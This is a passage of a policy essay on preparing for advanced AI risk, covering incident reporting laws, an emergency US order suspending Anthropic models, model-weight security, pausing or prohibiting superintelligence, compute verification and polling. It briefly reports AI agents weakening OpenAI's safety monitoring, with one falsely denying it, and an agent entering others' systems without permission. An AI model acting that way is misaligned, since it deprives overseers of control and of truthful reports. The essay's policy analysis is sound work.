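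The prime minister said that disclosure had taken "way too long," as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*. He was right, but only part of the delay came from a decision not to tell anyone:

| Stage | Days | Share of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds and documents the breach | 54 | 59% |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | 29 | 32% |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 9 | 10% |

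A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have removed 26 of the 92 days. The largest part of the delay would have remained because it came before anyone discovered the breach. Detecting breaches faster requires companies to monitor their agents while the agents are running.

The American laws would probably not have required a report at all. New York defines a critical incident as one of four things: theft of or tampering with a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is nearly the same. The Medicare agent injured nobody, and there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. When an incident does qualify, California gives developers 15 days after discovering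 it to report it, according to the law's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. (The legislative analysis wrongly counts the 15 days from the incident itself.) New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The agents that weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring come closer to counting, since one of them falsely denied doing it. But lawyers would have to decide whether the agents raised catastrophic risk enough to count, and a warning system shouldn't depend on that kind of legal judgment.

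Europe's rules come closer to covering a case like this. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the AI Act agree to submit a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But that report goes to the European Commission, so it wouldn't necessarily have reached Canberra any sooner.

A better law would cover any case in which an AI agent enters someone else's computer system without permission, and would require the developer to tell the owner as well as the regulator. Aviation has a similar reporting system. American pilots have reported near misses to a confidential system run by NASA since 1976, so investigators don't have to wait for a crash to learn about a hazard. A reporting office is inexpensive, and New York makes large developers pay for the state's office.

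The public will learn less than regulators because California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records law. California's first anonymized summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later. If victims or journalists keep discovering incidents before the regulator hears of them, the reporting system is failing.

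### A rehearsed plan with clear legal authority

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

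The episode shows that the government can get a company to withdraw a model worldwide within hours. That ability would be valuable in a real emergency, but almost everything else about the order is a reason to plan better.

The two sides disagreed about the facts. According to David Sacks, a former White House official whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyberweapon usable, and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow trick that exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. But outsiders couldn't judge who was right, because the letter gave no specific reason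 and the government had not published the order or its legal basis when Just Security examined it.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein considers the use of export-control law plausible but untested. He notes that nobody had used it to control access to an AI model before, and that it is unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that one provision the letter cited concerns military intelligence in specific countries, such as Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners from every country. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, objects that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods.

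According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce Department official told Congress in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Such a review might have caught two problems. The order could have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from fixing the flaw it was meant to address. It also hurt allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

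On June 26 the department let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions the following week, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The German broadcaster DW reports that the department could reimpose the restrictions.

A good emergency law would name the official who decides and the evidence required to act. The official could issue an order at once but would have to give written reasons within, say, three days. The order would end after two weeks unless a court extended it. The law would also offer milder options than a worldwide shutdown, such as blocking one function or keeping access open for hospitals and security teams.

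Officials then have to practice. A useful exercise could begin with a message saying that an agent has copied itself onto a university's computers. The message could arrive at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, which is when OpenAI's email reached Services Australia. The organizers would measure how long it takes for someone to read the message, for someone with authority to order the computers offline, and for the university to obey. If nothing goes wrong, the exercise was probably too easy. Two such exercises a year might cost a mid-sized government $1 million.

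### Securing models against theft

A stolen model is as hard to monitor or recall as an open-weight one. Preventing theft therefore reduces misuse and makes it harder for a rival state to catch up. It also lets a company slow down to address a safety problem with less fear that a thief will keep developing the model.

One defense is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If a model has two trillion weights stored at one byte (eight bits) each, copying all 16 trillion bits takes 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the only connection to the outside carries 10 megabits a second, copying them takes more than 18 days, which gives guards time to notice. Companies can also give fewer employees access and require two people to approve any copy.

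RAND researchers listed 38 ways to attack model weights in 2024 and concluded that developers would need help from governments to resist attacks by the most capable countries. California and New York require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights but set no minimum standard. New York requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign government stole the most dangerous model in the country and no one was hurt, the developer would have no duty under that provision to tell the state. The legislature could fix this with a short amendment removing the condition that someone be harmed.

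Strict security is the measure here most likely to slow developers, because researchers lose time to approvals and isolated computers. It also makes it harder for rival states to see what a company is doing, and some deterrence proposals depend on that visibility. Governments can test security by hiring people to try to steal a model. Developers can then fix the weaknesses the testers find before a real theft, which can't be undone once the stolen model is available for download.

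### Strengthening biological and cyber defenses

Suppliers of genetic material can refuse suspicious orders, but in most countries screening is voluntary. In a test made public in 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the order. A law requiring screening costs a government little beyond inspectors, who can keep placing test orders to see whether the law works.

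Early detection helps against both natural and deliberate outbreaks. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak 12 days earlier means an eighth as many people have caught it when the response begins. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar viruses in sewage, but this monitoring is failing if hospitals notice new outbreaks first. Reusable respirators, which cost roughly $30 each, can keep nurses and power-plant workers on the job before a vaccine exists.

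The equivalent in cybersecurity is installing fixes faster. If the hospital in the earlier example installed fixes within five days, it would be exposed for four days instead of 39. Much of the cost comes from replacing equipment whose maker no longer issues fixes. The figure to track is how long the slowest tenth of hospitals and utilities take to install fixes, because an average can hide their delays.

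Defenders also need AI models that can find security flaws, and a foreign government can cut off access to those models overnight, as events in June showed. A country that relies on one American model for its cyber defense should keep a second supplier or an open-weight model ready, even if the backup is somewhat worse.

### Guarding against concentrated power

This is the least developed of the six measures. SB 53 gives certain AI company employees a channel to report dangers, which helps as long as companies still need those employees. But New York's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government," so it offers little protection against officials who misuse AI within the law.

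Government purchasing contracts can require safeguards against coups, such as law-abiding AI from several suppliers, and records that the executive can't erase. Before the government accepts a system, independent testers would use a minister's account to order it to do something illegal, such as compile a list of opposition donors to investigate. The system would fail if it obeyed, or if it refused but left no record that a court could see. Such testing might cost $1 million or $2 million for a $100 million contract.

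The test of switching off an office's AI for a day belongs here too, and it costs only some lost output.

### False assurance, large firms and abuse of power

Preparation can create false confidence. A company may publish an excellent plan and ignore it, and legislators who have passed a reporting law may think they have dealt with superintelligence. The remedy is to measure and publish results that can embarrass the people responsible, such as the number of days until notification. Good results are a reason to expect fewer and smaller disasters, but they would not save anyone if MIRI is right about superintelligence, and they should not make a government more willing to accept a dangerous model.

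The worry that precautions will entrench large firms applies more to some measures than others. New York's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who also pay the office's costs. The state exempts academic research at universities in the state. If anything, this gives small rivals a slight advantage. Lists of approved users are more likely to entrench powerful companies. In June, the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for selected organizations, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Such a list can easily leave out small security firms and foreign hospitals, so it needs published criteria and a way to apply.

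The June order is the best evidence that the risk of government abuse is real. Anthropic was already in court over a Pentagon blacklisting, and the defense secretary celebrated the new restrictions as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. These facts don't prove that the order was a punishment, but if it was, a company in Anthropic's position would have had trouble proving it.

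Refusing to write an emergency law wouldn't remove the government's power, because it already found that power in export rules Congress had written for other purposes. A law that applied the same criteria to all developers, required written reasons and set a time limit would make the power harder to abuse. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process. The objection is strongest where courts are weak or legislatures renew emergency powers without debate. Governments in those places should begin with reporting, software repair and disease monitoring, which give them little power over anyone.

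### A plan for a country of 20 million people

A country with 20 million people, no leading AI company and $50 million a year to spend can't inspect Anthropic or protect OpenAI's models from theft, so it should focus on hearing about problems and withstanding them. The costs below are illustrative.

| Item | Cost per year | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Faster software fixes for hospitals, water and power | $18 million | The slowest tenth still take over a week |
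| Sewage monitoring ($6 million) and respirators ($9 million) | $15 million | Hospitals detect outbreaks first |
| A technical team of 25 people | $10 million | Foreign news reports keep surprising it |
| A 24-hour incident desk and two exercises | $4 million | Nobody with authority answers within two hours |
| Tests of the government's own AI | $2 million | A system obeys an unlawful order |
| Inspectors for genetic-material orders | $1 million | Suppliers fill test orders |

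The respirator money buys 300,000 a year, enough after five years for 1.5 million essential workers.

The first steps cost almost nothing. In the first three months, the government should give AI companies one emergency contact, name the official who can order a public system offline, and begin drafting the emergency law. It can also put a 72-hour notice rule in every AI purchasing contract. One country of this size has little influence over an American developer, but ten buying together have more, and they can agree to share any warning one of them receives.

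The plan costs $2.50 a person each year. At $10 million per life, it breaks even if it prevents an average of five deaths a year. If there is a 3% chance by 2050 of a global catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and that chance is spread evenly over 24 years, the average citizen's risk of dying in one is about 125 in a million each year. The plan would break even by removing one five-hundredth of that risk. For a skeptic who puts the chance at 0.1%, the plan would have to remove about 6% of the risk, which is harder to believe. But the skeptic can also count the lives saved when hospitals avoid cyberattacks and catch epidemics sooner, including ordinary ones, and saving only five lives a year this way would cover the plan's cost.

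If the legislature provided only $25 million, the country should fully fund the incident desk, the exercises and the tests of government AI, since together they cost just $6 million and are of little use if they start after an emergency. It could buy respirators more slowly and begin the software work with the hospitals and water companies that take longest to install fixes.

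## Choosing whether to race, slow down, pause or prohibit

Those preparations help however fast AI develops, but governments also have to decide whether to change the speed. They have four broad options. Racing means building more capable AI as fast as possible. Slowing down, or pacing, means delaying some steps of development without stopping all of them. A pause stops work on more capable models until a set date or a specified finding. A prohibition makes it illegal to build superintelligence until people can show that it would be safe. If experts still disagree about safety when a pause reaches its end date, the pause expires, whereas a prohibition would stay in force.

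### Racing

President Trump's case for racing, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Racing also has support outside his administration. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

The administration also argues that AI's benefits are too large to delay. Trump's science adviser, Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity." In September Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution.

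The White House has responded to the danger with self-regulation. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed its one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord asks companies to accept several layers of checks, including outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding."

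Racing makes sense if China would press on whatever the United States did, and if coming second would be worse than the added danger of rushing. This argument is strongest against a slowdown by the United States alone. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing yet, and a race would raise the risk of war and leave less time for safety work. If the racers have underestimated the danger, they may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

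### Slowing down

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei was among them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary.

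The letter was easier to support because its signers did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the effort and said the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future." Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that without groundwork, governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse mechanisms. The order that gave Anthropic less than ninety minutes to cut off foreign users is an example of a worse mechanism.

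By September 12 the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law to bring it about. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarizes most of its elements:

- Companies assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally.
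- Government agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and the government can block a training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank examiners do.
- Companies wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.
- An agency holds back any model that reaches a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

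Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. That would hardly matter if a new generation of models took a year to build, but it would matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion. If each generation needs help from the one before, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, and a 60-day wait allows at most six. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26.

Häggström considers this hopelessly weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations would be needed once AI can improve itself. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. These totals overstate the delay, because people and older models can keep working during each wait. But Anthropic's rule bars only research on making future models more capable, so safety researchers could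 use the new model first. This is an advantage if someone outside the company checks which research counts as safety.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but it suggests there was plenty of useful work to do.

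One company recommends 60 days but adopts 14, which is evidence that voluntary limits will be too weak. Amodei agrees that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which companies would raise only after proving their safeguards work. Parekh notes that OpenAI names no enforcer, although it disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September.

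David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning regulated companies would shape the rules to their advantage. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models can't. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when users can download them and remove their safeguards.

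That reply partly supports Sacks's point, because it implies that small developers should carry some of the burden. A better answer is to write the law so that it doesn't burden most of them. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would not affect a startup that adapts an existing model to read invoices. Sacks's objection would be right about a bill that required that startup to host permanent evaluators.

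In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a different objection: the industry should not police itself, and Amodei's company is currently winning the race. This is a good reason not to let Amodei choose the thresholds, but it also supports having a law.

If the United States slows down alone, it could lose its lead. If the lead is six months and each wait takes the full 90 days, the waits for two generations would use it up. Amodei therefore wants to keep restricting exports of chips to China while seeking an agreement with it. Congress had passed none of his plan by early December. Democrats will control both houses from January, but any bill will still need Trump's signature.

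### Pausing

Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, who both think the danger is high, have called for a pause. VandeHei and Allen describe reporting that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also want to stop training new models.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. But Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," because he thinks that it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. The two positions are compatible, since a company can want the ability to pause without wanting to pause. Häggström does want AI development to stop, and he compares it to driving at 90 kilometers an hour near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 85.

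A pause reduces risk only if people use the time. Researchers could improve methods for finding hidden aims in models, governments could set up inspections, and companies could repair software before attackers get better tools. Lawmakers should state in advance which of these tasks the pause is for, or they will be unable to tell when it has worked.

One test for ending a pause could be whether auditors can find hidden aims that researchers have planted in AI models. If auditors found 30 out of 30, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, because auditors who miss 10% of planted aims would get a perfect score 4% of the time (0.9^30). To be similarly confident that auditors miss fewer than 1%, researchers would need to see them find about 300 out of 300. Planted aims may also be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, so a perfect score alone would not justify ending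 a pause.

The best technical objection to a pause is that companies could keep buying chips during it and then train a much larger model as soon as it ended. If available computing power and training efficiency each tripled every year, the first model trained after a two-year pause could use the equivalent of 81 times as much computing power as the last one before it (9 × 9). Without a pause, developers would have made that jump in smaller steps and might have noticed problems along the way.

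Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chip purchases or by raising the limit gradually. If they let effective computing power triple every six months, with tests at each step, the 81-fold increase would take two years. The objection is therefore strongest against a pause that ends all at once. A gradual restart avoids the sudden jump but makes the whole policy longer and more expensive.

A pause also delays new medicines and other benefits. By the earlier calculation, a year's delay would have to lower extinction risk by as much as 0.73 percentage points to break even. Less would be lost if people could keep using existing models. Hospitals and laboratories have barely begun to use what AI can already do, so some benefits would keep arriving.

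### Prohibition

Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot." The most detailed plan for doing so is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and two other MIRI researchers (2025).

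Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. The coalition would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models and developing narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

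A related proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would not require inspectors to prove what a developer intended. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and treats any unauthorized development above its limits as an attempt to build it. Inspectors would need to prove only that the work took place.

Scher and colleagues would lift the ban once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that their methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place. That could take decades. They think waiting to act is dangerous because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. Once one exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires far more intrusive inspections.

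A shorter pause might be enough if AI could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues respond that early systems may not be good enough at it, and that systems that are good enough might already be too dangerous to trust. This is a serious objection to relying on AI for the research, but it doesn't prove that doing so would fail.

Prohibition makes sense if the danger is very high, no solution is near and the ban would hold worldwide. If the danger turned out to be small, people would have given up decades of progress. The ban could also lead to oppression, since it involves tracking AI chips and monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions but could escalate to disrupting another country's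 project, which might start the kind of war that the agreement is meant to prevent.

### How inspectors could check a limit

Any international limit needs verification, because neither the United States nor China would trust the other's word. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues propose four kinds of check:

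- Governments locate existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections.
- They track new chips from the factory, and owners must keep any group larger than 16 high-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored data center.
- Inspectors with physical access check whether those chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this work.
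- Investigators interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people, or even fewer, have the skills to advance the most capable AI.

By a rough calculation, the limit of 10^24 operations leaves room for some cheating before it becomes dangerous. Suppose a high-end chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would need two years to reach the limit, so small groups of chips are a minor concern. A thousand hidden chips, costing about $31 million, would reach it in 12 days, but they would need more than three years for a run of 10^26 operations, the American threshold for the most powerful models. Finishing that run in three months would take about 13,000 chips, which are much harder to hide.

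More efficient training would gradually remove that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the requirement would be 81 times lower after four years, and the thousand hidden chips could train a model as capable as today's 10^26-operation model in two weeks. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own.

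The draft also restricts research, which is its most controversial feature. It does so because a new method that needed few chips could defeat the whole system, and inspectors couldn't detect it by counting chips. Developers can also make an existing model more capable by letting it reason for longer, without a large new training run.

Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. If 500 people work on a secret program and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that nobody does is under 1% (0.99^500). With 20 people, it is 82%. If AI did more of the research, secret teams could be smaller, and severe punishment would make people less willing to speak out.

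In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the agreement they proposed would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that technical progress could weaken it. Since then, AI has begun to speed up AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI. Governments that may want a verifiable limit in 2028 therefore have good reason to start counting chips now, even if they never impose the limit.

### Where diplomacy stands

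The United States and China are talking about AI, but they haven't agreed to limit it. In May 2026, Trump said he and President Xi had discussed working together on guardrails (Salvador, 2026, *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*). After a summit in September, the White House announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents. The channel fits the first stage of MIRI's plan, which focuses on transparency and confidence-building because the political will for a full agreement doesn't exist.

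Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

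Other efforts have produced more text but lack the most important countries. On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

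Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global AI framework with independent oversight. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. These initiatives do not yet give inspectors access to a data center, so an international pause or prohibition could not be verified today.

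### Matching the policy to the beliefs

In the table, "danger" means the chance of an existential catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence with methods similar to today's. It is higher than the overall risk because the overall risk includes the possibility that nobody builds it. For example, if superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving by a certain date and the overall risk from it is 3%, the danger is 10%. The boundaries are rough. "Verifiable" means inspectors could detect a serious violation in time to act.

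| Superintelligence could arrive | Danger if built | Limits are verifiable | Policy favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2040 | Any level | Yes or no | Keep developing AI, prepare for accidents and build inspection methods |
| Within five years | Below 1%, and a rival's victory would be worse | Yes or no | Race, but keep the inexpensive precautions |
| Within five years | 1% to 10% | No | Slow down by national law, as far as the lead allows |
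| Within five years | 1% to 10% | Yes | Slow down jointly, and pause if models fail agreed tests |
| Within five years | Above 10%, but a few years of research could reduce it | Yes | Pause jointly, with a test for ending the pause and a gradual restart |
| Within five years | Above 10%, with no solution in sight | Yes | Prohibit superintelligence |
| Within five years | Above 10% | No | Pause at home for as long as the lead allows, and use the time to negotiate inspections |

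## Deciding when fear helps and when it harms

A government can carry out these policies only if enough people support them, which tempts advocates to frighten the public and opponents to soothe it. Researchers can measure some of the effects of such messages. Warnings often change what people believe and feel without changing what they do.

### What Americans believed in September 2026

Within a week of Coxon's resignation, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. Together they made up 63% of respondents, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another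 22% saw a very small risk or none. Its headline goes further than the poll, because Public First asked people how big the risk was, not how they felt about it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 38% of adults in its national sample were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

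Earlier polls with different wording produced much lower numbers. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth," and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

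| What the pollster asked about | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% |
| Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 2023 | 46% |
| Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | May–June 2026 | 27% |

Some of the spread may reflect growing alarm, but the wording matters too. More things "could potentially threaten" survival than are likely to end it, and people can be concerned about an event without expecting it. Someone who puts the risk at 3% could truthfully say yes to every question in the table except the last. Naming AI may also affect the answers, since 41% were concerned when YouGov asked only whether "a technology" would end the human race.

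Answers about policy depend just as much on the choices offered. When Public First offered two positions, 48% said AI was "good enough" and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, although most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. A legislator who cites the 48% as support for a pause is probably counting many people who would have chosen a slowdown if offered one.

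Most Americans support some restraint on AI, however the question is worded. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes a poll of 1,277 adults in which 55% called slowing AI development a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while 73% cared more about safe development than a national lead. In October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The evidence for the "new high" in the Reuters headline is weaker. The share who thought AI was harming society rose from 36% to 39% in a month, which could easily be chance in a poll with a three-point margin of error.

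### Politics and the fear of other people

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a similar reversal. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%. The presidency had changed parties in between, and the new president championed AI, so some of these answers may reflect opinions of Trump.

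The partisan gap varies by question. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, a gap of 24 points. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans favored strict regulation, a gap of only five points. Democrats and Republicans agree more about strict regulation than about how dangerous AI is. A campaign that makes belief in the danger a test of party loyalty could destroy that agreement.

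Quinnipiac also found that 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Worrying more about misuse is reasonable even for someone who takes loss of control seriously, because misuse includes everything from fraud to engineered viruses, and people have seen tools turned into weapons before. Distrust of the industry may also contribute, since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A speaker who wants faster software fixes in hospitals can start from the worry about misuse, since the fixes also help protect against autonomous AI agents.

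### What research on frightening messages has found

In the 1960s the psychologist Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets urging them to get a tetanus shot. Some booklets were much more frightening than others, but this made little difference to how many students got the shot. Practical instructions made a larger difference, with about 28% of students going if the booklet included a campus map and asked them to plan a time, compared with 3% of the others.

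Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed an influential explanation in 1992. People first judge whether a threat is serious and likely to affect them. If so, they judge whether some response would work and whether they could carry it out. Those who think they can do something try to reduce the danger, while those who feel helpless try to reduce their fear by denying the threat or avoiding the subject.

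In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 127 papers, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages had a modest effect, moving attitudes, intentions and behavior by 0.29 standard deviations compared with milder messages or none. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who got the frightening message would show the stronger response about 58% of the time.

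Frightening messages had a positive effect on average, even when they didn't tell people they could do something effective. They worked better when they did, and when they asked for a single action rather than a repeated one. Tannenbaum's team found no sign that denial, which may be a common reaction, generally makes a warning backfire.

The 0.29 figure shouldn't be applied to AI. Most of the studies concerned health, where the action protects the person who takes it and doctors largely agree that it works. No comparable action lets individuals protect themselves from superintelligence. A letter to a legislator helps only if many other people write too, and experts disagree about which laws would reduce the risk. Many experiments also measured intentions shortly after the message, while a political campaign can last for years.

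The advice to offer a workable action carries over better. Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reported in 2009 that frightening images of climate change caught people's attention but often left them feeling unable to do anything. Jain's poll fits that pattern. More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction from AI was likely did not rank AI among their top two issues, and they made up a quarter of all voters. Helplessness is one possible reason. Another is that people don't believe what they tell pollsters firmly enough to act on it.

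### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent about 50 minutes on questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience to estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention" (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

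Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. That overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the medians are midpoints of those ranges. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept the same answer. Newcomers moved most, with 9 of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it.

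The audience was unusual because they had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and the respondents' starting median was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Only about half of the 180 people present answered both surveys, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk. The study had no comparison group and no later survey to check whether the change lasted, and Soares was helping to measure the effect of his own talk. He and Kestin didn't ask whether people felt afraid or did anything afterward.

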